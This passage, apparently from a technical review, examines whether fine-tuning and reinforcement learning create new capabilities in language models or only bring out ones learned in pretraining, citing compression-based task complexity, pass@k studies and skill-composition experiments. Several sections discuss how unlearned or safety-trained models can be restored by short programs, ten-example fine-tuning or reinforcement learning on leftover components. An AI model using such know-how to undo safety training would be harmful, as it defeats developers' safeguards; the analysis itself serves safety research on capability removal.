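A program built from training examples contains those examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions. To keep such programs short, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress the examples. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. This is the same quantity as the pretraining loss. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, which mostly reflects what is new to the model.

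Another kind of program stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. Most adapters here take 16 bits per weight. The program does not need to contain the adapter's training data, since only the finished program counts. A simpler kind of program stores a compressed prompt, unpacks it and puts it in front of every question.

The scripts take up about 2,000 to 8,400 bits, which is a large part of the shortest programs and a negligible part of the longest.

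All these lengths are upper bounds. Any program that reaches a score proves that the shortest one is no longer than it, but no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so a shorter one may exist. The measurements can therefore show that a model needs little added information to do a task, but not that it needs a lot. The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not report the difference $I(T_\delta;\theta)$.

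### Results on school mathematics

The main test is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The three models tested are SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Their developers have published the training data as well as the weights. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, was enough to raise Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

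Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, its compressed prompt was only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That is too short to explain arithmetic, but long enough for a few examples that show a model what form an answer should take. The low starting scores were therefore probably due largely to answers in the wrong form. There was a similar effect in English-to-French translation, where a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

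To see how task complexity changes during training, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B when their weights were random, after pretraining, and after post-training. Their best GSM8K score with Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Pretraining clearly supplied something essential, but a random network cannot read English either, so the comparison does not separate mathematical ability from language. An oracle model, pretrained on the same text without the mathematics, would separate them much better.

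Reaching the best score took longer programs than reaching a good one. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best score took a program of $5 \times 10^6$ bits (about 600 kilobytes) on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple rules such as avoiding commas. SmolLM3's GSM8K scores levelled off only at $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the best program stored a complete fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuning data come to only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights, and it would take up less than 4 megabytes. That is still about a thousand times the few kilobytes in the headline results.

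After post-training, this length fell sharply. Lengthening the program beyond about $10^4$ bits, a little over a kilobyte, barely changed the scores of either post-trained model. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the drop in length as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what pretraining taught. On this view, the pretrained model already had the capability but needed a long program to reach it, and after post-training a short one was enough.

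Both models' post-training included training data for both tests, which may partly explain the collapse, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. SmolLM3's data, for example, contained questions derived from the GSM8K training set. A program that carries more such problems would add little to a model that has already been trained on them. To separate the effects, Vergara-Browne and colleagues plotted the same comparison for two other tasks. SmolLM3 also went through an intermediate stage of training, on 3.2 trillion tokens, between its first stage and its post-training. Some of the rise from 58.4% to 82.8% may come from that stage, and some may be new learning.

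None of this affects the results for base models, because they had not yet gone through post-training. If they had seen similar problems during pretraining, that would fit the hypothesis, though answers memorised from the test itself would inflate the scores. What short programs achieve with base models is therefore better evidence for superficiality than the collapse is.

### Scores that keep rising with more examples

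Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, read the original hypothesis as implying that a small number of examples should exhaust what fine-tuning can achieve. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task and found no such limit. Accuracy $A$, in per cent, grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

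$$A = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the fitted values were $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The formula gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500 in the training set. Each doubling of the data raises accuracy by about 10% of its current value. The same model's coding performance improved by only about 3% of its current value per doubling. The formula for mathematics cannot hold indefinitely, because it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

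To see where the gains came from, Raghavendra and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. They also found the same trend in the mathematics results on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems that the models were less likely to have seen.

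In a comparison that bears directly on the evidence from 2023, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the first model's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. A judge that rewards the style of a chat assistant can evidently miss a large difference in ability, which weakens any preference-based argument for the hypothesis.

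Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score is part of their definition. A modest score may need little information and a very high one a lot, so a rising curve doesn't contradict their claim. Their own data support this more strongly than their reply does. The enlarged GSM8K training set they used has 395,000 examples and compresses to about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, or 76 bits per example. At that rate, all 7,500 examples behind the power law would take about 70 kilobytes. The true figure may be several times higher, because the enlarged set contains many near-duplicates, which compress unusually well. It would still be tiny compared with the 24 terabytes of text in the first stage of Olmo3-7B's training. Thousands of examples can therefore keep improving a model while adding fairly little information to it.

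This reply weakens the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claimed that almost everything comes from pretraining, which experiments could contradict. The new version requires only that many tasks have a fairly short program that achieves a fairly high score, and hardly any single experiment could refute that. It allows post-training to teach new skills, as long as they take up few bits.

Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that later training can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data end, and wrote a direct question about each, along with a harder one that required combining the new fact with another. For example, the direct question might be which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one who that artist's father is. Before any training on the events, the base model answered 12% of the harder questions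 correctly. Fine-tuning on the events and the direct questions raised this to 37%, or to 55% if the model had first practised multi-step questions on older material.

A model can therefore gain knowledge after pretraining and use it to some extent. This contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis, although a hundred new facts are consistent with the words "almost entirely". The fine-tuned models also got many of the harder questions wrong, often because they recalled the event incorrectly.

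### Gains that the output layer cannot explain

The criticism from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, concerns where in the network the changes happen. The last layer of a language model multiplies the final internal activity $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the scores of all possible next tokens:

$$z = W h$$

Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to $W$ alone can achieve. Such a change can restyle the output, but it leaves the computation in the earlier layers as it was. They took the base versions of Llama-2, kept all the earlier layers fixed, and trained a change $\Delta W$ so that

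$$z = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

gave nearly the same probabilities as the official chat model. This is a form of distillation, in which the chat model acts as the teacher.

On GSM8K, a mathematics test, the smaller base model solved 3.7% of the problems. It solved 14.0% with the new output layer, and the chat model solved 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, and all of the gain on tests of harmful and toxic output. In one problem, the base model with the new layer set out every step in the chat model's orderly style but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894, while the chat model got the correct total of \$694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, especially for reasoning.

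Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to the last layer. When they changed only that layer in Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and performed poorly at mathematics. The length is unsurprising because the output layer of a model like Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, which take up some 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. A change to one layer can contain much more information than a change that reaches every layer.

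For removal, the number of bits matters more than the layer, because someone with a copy of the weights can change any layer. But this does not explain the 42% of the gain that the output layer missed. That part might come from abilities the base model already had but that only changes to earlier layers can bring out, or from something the chat model learned later, and the number of bits alone is not enough to determine which.

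### What it takes to bring a capability back

Other experiments have produced large gains from very small changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, which raised a post-trained model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, though the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

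If a few kilobytes can bring a capability out of a base model, a change of about the same size should be able to restore it after unlearning, as long as unlearning left the basis for it in the weights. The output-layer experiment is an example. The new layer stopped the base model from giving harmful answers on the test set, but every earlier layer was unchanged, so putting back the old layer would bring those answers back. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a chat model's safety training.

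The condition does not hold automatically. A short program can also destroy information. Setting every weight to zero takes one line of code, and no short program could undo it. The small size of an unlearning update is therefore no proof that the update can easily be reversed. The test has to start from the unlearned model and ask how long a program must be to restore the capability. In the notation of task complexity, with $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model and $\theta_o$ for the oracle, removal requires

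$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_u) \approx C(T_\delta \mid \theta_o)$$

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest also using their measure to assess the risk of releasing a model's weights. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, releasing its weights does not make the task much easier.

This comparison works better for broad capabilities than for single facts. A ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, so a 4,000-bit program could contain a hundred of them. If such a program makes an unlearned model output a number, the number may have come from the program. The same is true of the hundred news events, which would probably also fit into a few kilobytes. Knowledge of virology would not fit, so a program of that size that restored it would have to draw on what is still in the weights.

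Between these extremes, researchers need ways to tell teaching from elicitation. *Bits That Count* reports that the two can be distinguished by how much generalisable information a model picks up during training, and that a few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit a large part of a model's best performance. The measure of information comes from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for elicitation more directly, by comparing the target model with similar models believed to lack the behaviour. The experimenter trains a random fraction of each model's weights, typically for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from training all the weights. If this ratio is much higher for the target model than for the others, the target probably had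 the behaviour already.

The number of bits can also understate the work of restoring a capability, because it doesn't include the work of finding the program. An adapter may fit into a small file and still take hundreds of thousands of examples to train, and for a hazardous subject those examples may be hard to get. A prompt or a handful of training texts takes much less work. Once someone has trained an adapter that restores a capability, they can share the file, and the next person needs no training data.

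## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities the base model lacked

The evidence that post-training only selects among existing capabilities is strongest for style and format and weakest for reasoning. Developers train reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so the dispute over whether post-training can create capabilities has centred on that method.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

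In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For coding, it runs the code on test cases. An answer $y$ to a problem $x$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

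$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x, y)\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers. The model learns only from its own attempts, without being shown a correct solution.

A common version, called GRPO, compares the attempts at one problem with each other. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ gets the weight

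$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can improve it. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, a group of eight attempts contains a right answer about 8% of the time. At 0.01%, it does so less than once in a thousand groups. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this also limits what training can find. A base model writes sensible answers often enough to earn some reward, but an answer very different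 from its typical ones is usually nonsense and earns none.

### Counting many attempts

To find out whether training added a capability, researchers need to know what the base model could already do, and one attempt per problem is a poor guide. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a developer's report on a new base model, notes that such models often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The report (2026) therefore uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

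$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following estimate over all the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem but lower with many. Suppose the trained model solves half the problems in a test on 60% of attempts and never solves the other half, while the base model solves every problem on 1% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30% on average and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 92%.

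Lucky guesses also raise scores when $k$ is high. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with a sound solution to 23. On AIME, after easily guessed problems were removed, the base model had a sound solution to at least five of the seven hard problems it solved, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base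 models' results, though a difference of one or two problems is too small to show which model is better.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of harder quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved around 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. On 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Results for coding and for problems with images followed the same pattern.

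Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. Over 450 steps, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems outside the training set, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They conclude that the training makes correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

However, the base model does not always overtake its trained version as the number of attempts grows. In the same study, six versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with a different algorithm, all scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These differences amount to only one to six problems, and a test on which the base model already scores 96% leaves little room to show an expansion. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from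 A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-weight base model overtook its trained version on AIME, but that a 32-billion-weight trained model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. It recommends caution with pass@k, which also depends on the sampling settings.

The clearest evidence for elicitation comes from small models on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. In that comparison, the base model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. When it was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29.

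### Similar scores without training

A base model that needs 256 attempts to produce a correct answer is of limited use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got better single answers from base models without training them or checking the answers.

Their starting point is the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's distribution, so that likely answers become likelier still. If so, one can sharpen it directly. They raise the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

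$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, gives a different result from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with B and then splits evenly among three endings, so each B answer has a probability of 20%. With $\alpha = 2$, sharpening only the first token favours B, by $0.6^2$ to $0.4^2$. Sharpening whole answers favours A, by $0.4^2$ to $3 \times 0.2^2$, because A leads to the most likely single answer. In reasoning, sharpening whole answers therefore steers the model away from likely openings that lead only to low-probability solutions.

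Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. They take a draft, rewrite it from a random point onwards, and randomly accept or reject the new version, with odds that depend mainly on the probability the base model assigns to each version. They repeat this many times as the answer grows. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

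| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, sharpened whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, sharpening whole answers recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and low temperature alone recovered about two thirds. Sharpening whole answers generates almost nine times as many tokens, however. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the comparison on programming somewhat favours sampling. Still, most of the improvement in mathematics was evidently available in the base model, and lucky guessing can't explain it.

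### Skills made from other skills

These results come mostly from subjects that pretraining covers heavily. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) write in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that the ProRL paper (2025) argues that prolonged training can make a model solve problems its base model misses even with extensive sampling. But with ordinary models it is hard to rule out that pretraining contained something similar, so several teams have invented tasks whose components they control.

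Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. One, func_16, collapses repeated letters, so "aab" becomes "ab". The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the final answer, and tested the model on functions that had not appeared in those problems.

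Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. A version trained on single functions reached about 90% on those but stayed near zero on three. A version fine-tuned on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems also stayed near zero on three. If each of three applications succeeded 90% of the time, a model that could chain them would get about 73% right. The original 5% was therefore due more to failing to chain functions than to failing to apply them, and the trained model had only partly overcome this. Yuan and colleagues report that training also raised pass@k on difficult combinations that the starting model almost never solved.

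Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data. The data consisted of single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working one step at a time exceeded that limit. The base network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the network reliably solved such problems in 16 attempts.

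The network did so by developing new shortcuts. For example, it replaced "bae" with "a", which combines the two steps above. Early in training it mostly got better at single steps, and the shortcuts overtook them after about 12,500 iterations. Because 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve step by step, the network could earn rewards before it had any shortcuts. Fine-tuning on its own successful answers also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid, because this method trains the network to copy every step of a successful answer, including any invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failed answers, which makes steps that often appear in them less likely.

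The token limit accounts for some of the gap, because a base network with room for longer answers might have solved some of these problems one step at a time. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits. The model's shortcuts also carried over to a type of circuit that training had never required.

### Which training problems help

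Models do not automatically learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found large gains on those skills, little reliable improvement on problems that combined them, and almost none on problems that needed a new strategy. Single-function training failed similarly in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result it describes as in tension with theirs. Its model had the separate skills and was trained on problems with three to five parts, yet improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples.

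Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. An answer counted only if every step was right. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well. The model in *Select and Improve* may have started with problems that were too hard for it, whereas the one trained by Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems that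 it could sometimes solve.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much pretraining text used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The examples in this setting took only two operations to solve. When these examples made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to the second setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Adding mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on narrower data before reinforcement learning begins, also helped. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

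Larger models also learn to extend combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that one answer fed into the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, however, so the gains could reflect either a new ability or more reliable use of an old one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that the skill can also be uneven, using a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its models handled more numbers than they had trained on, but kept failing on certain arrangements of the same operations.

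### Gains, losses and longer training

An overall score can hide gains when losses outweigh them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found more losses than gains in the models they compared.

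Some of this movement is chance. A problem that a model solves once in 250 attempts on average will go unsolved in about 36% of tests with 256 attempts, so retesting the base model would also produce some "new" successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* also reports a result that is harder to attribute to chance. When training used only problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. Under the GRPO formula, a group of answers that all fail produces no update, so this experiment presumably weighted failures differently.

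The amount of training also matters, but the results are mixed. In the experiment that followed a single model, pass@256 fell as training continued, although Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued training for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, and even with formatting mistakes ignored, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied the method to a model with a trillion weights, reports that filtering out easy problems extended what the model could solve, but concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot fundamentally transcend" the boundary set by pretraining.

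### What counts as new

Much of the disagreement is about whether to describe the same change as a new capability or as the sharpening of an existing one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model chooses each step correctly 30% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.15%. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 35% of attempts. This can be called sharpening because each correct step was already common in the base model, or a new capability because the base model would almost never have produced the complete solution in a realistic number of attempts.

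Yuan and colleagues take the second view, defining new skills as strategies that combine existing capabilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model's attempts already contain a correct solution. The attempts usually do on familiar mathematics but often don't on the invented tasks, so both sets of findings can be right.

The practical definition is more useful when the goal is removal, because an ability that takes 170,000 attempts to produce is as useless to most people as one the model lacks. By that definition, reinforcement learning does add capabilities, at least in controlled settings. There is much weaker evidence that it does so when earlier training has not supplied suitable components.

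### Removing a capability that was built late

A developer who finds that reinforcement learning has taught a model something dangerous can go back to the copy saved before that training, which isn't an option for pretrained knowledge. But this also discards everything useful the training taught. Unlearning would try to remove only the dangerous part, which may be easier than removing pretrained knowledge. The developer knows which training produced the skill and can compare the weights before and after, and the model has had less time to build other abilities on top of it.

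But the components would remain. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two-operation examples making up 1% of the pretraining text were enough for reinforcement learning to extend the model to 20 operations. In a few hundred training steps, Yuan and colleagues taught their model to combine functions, using only a check on the final answer. Someone with a copy of the weights might use reinforcement learning to recombine the components after unlearning. This would be easier for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack works, than for biology, where the check may require a laboratory.

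Removal could therefore succeed in this case and still offer little protection. The natural baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, which had the components of the skill but not the skill itself. If relearning the skill takes as much training as learning it did originally, the skill has been removed by the definition used here, even if that training is only a few hundred steps. To make the skill harder to rebuild, a developer would also have to remove the components, which may be ordinary programming or chemistry knowledge that the model needs for other work.

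To test whether skills built late in training are easier to remove, researchers would have to teach a model to combine skills it already has, make it unlearn the combination, and compare how much training it needs to relearn the combination with how much it needed at first. The composition experiments by Yuan, Abdulsalam, Zhang and their colleagues cover only the initial learning. Experiments that remove facts learned in fine-tuning come closer to this test, but a fact has no components from which further training could rebuild it.

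## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Fine-tuning can make a model stop showing a capability in several ways. It may delete the computation that produced the capability, or strengthen a competing computation that then determines the output. It may also leave the original computation running and add a small correction on top. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) called such a correction a wrapper, and concluded from experiments on small networks that fine-tuning typically produces one.

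### Networks that count letters

Jain and colleagues needed networks whose capabilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they trained a network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter it had to count was usually "a". They then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count only "b".

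Some of the fine-tuning data included a deliberate shortcut: every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could find the number of "b"s by counting the "a"s and adding one. Networks that had seen very little counting of "b" in pretraining (one counting example in a thousand) learned the shortcut. They did well on "b" when the pattern held but badly otherwise. Their accuracy on "a" also fell quickly, so they appeared from their outputs to have lost the ability to count "a".

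Jain and colleagues then looked for the neurons whose deletion would most improve performance on the old task. In networks fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced accuracy on counting "b". Finding those neurons requires examples of the old task, but a list of 15 neurons carries very little information, so the neurons were probably blocking a computation that still worked.

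A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, gave similar evidence. In most settings it could recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network about as well as from the original. It did worse when pretraining had included little counting of "b" and fine-tuning used a higher learning rate.

The last test was to train the networks to count "a" again. The networks recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if at least a tenth of the counting examples in pretraining had been about "b", and in about 3,000 steps if almost none had been. A network pretrained to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate.

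The fast recoveries are clear cases of suppression. The slow one is harder to classify because it took 3,000 steps, two thirds of what the comparison network needed, so fine-tuning may have partly removed the capability. Jain and colleagues also found the wrapper in this setting, so a few neurons can evidently block a capability even when ordinary retraining restores it slowly.

### Plot twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained on a version of TinyStories with instructions. In pretraining, the networks learned to write short stories with requested features, such as a plot twist or a bad ending. The researchers then tried to remove the twists by fine-tuning on three variants of filtered data at two learning rates. The oracle was a network that had seen no twists in pretraining.

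The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist as Jain and colleagues trained six fine-tuned networks to write twists again. Before this retraining, four of the networks still put a twist in 31% to 69% of their stories, so the fine-tuning had not suppressed twists very well. The other two, whose fine-tuning combined filtering with randomisation, started at the oracle's level.

| Network | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
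|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The fine-tuned networks relearned faster, but the oracle had caught up by 3,000 steps. The figures are also rough. All but one of the 28 percentages Jain and colleagues report for this test match multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% is two stories.

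The loss is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on counting a handful of stories. Within 30 to 300 steps, the loss of the fine-tuned networks fell to a level that the oracle never reached. Probing also showed that fine-tuning removed almost no information about twists at the lower learning rate, and only somewhat more at the higher rate. The TinyStories check therefore supports the wrapper account in networks that write very simple English.

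### How small an update can be

If fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper, a small change to the weights should be enough to produce its effects. One way to test this is to allow only a small change and see how well the model learns. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trained only the product of two thin matrices that they added to it:

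$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, the two have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The number 8 is the rank of the update. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the update's effect on an input $x$ is

$$BAx = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

A rank-one update $ba^\top$ to a weight matrix changes the output only along $b$, in proportion to the input's component along $a$. It has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $a$. A rank-8 update is a sum of eight rank-one updates.

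Hu and colleagues report that changing the weight matrices by a matrix of rank one or two can be enough to fine-tune GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights and matrices 12,288 wide. When they used rank 4 for two kinds of matrix, the file for a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because they restricted the changes to low rank, their results show that a low-rank change is often sufficient, but not whether unrestricted fine-tuning produces one.

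A more drastic restriction is to train only a few numbers for the whole model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put $d$ trainable numbers in a list $z$ and used a fixed random projection $P$ to spread them over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values, $d$, with which training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed about 200 values to reach that threshold at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that these values fit in less than a kilobyte, which is consistent with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later found for mathematics.

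The 90% criterion is lenient on yes-or-no tasks. Guessing gets about half the answers right, so if full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target of 76.5% requires only about three quarters of the gain over guessing. The trends are more informative than the exact numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although the model had not trained on any of them. Across published models, larger ones tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension.

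Like a short program, a low-rank update can destroy a capability as well as suppress it. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and the first carries the signal for some capability. Here are two possible changes to its weights:

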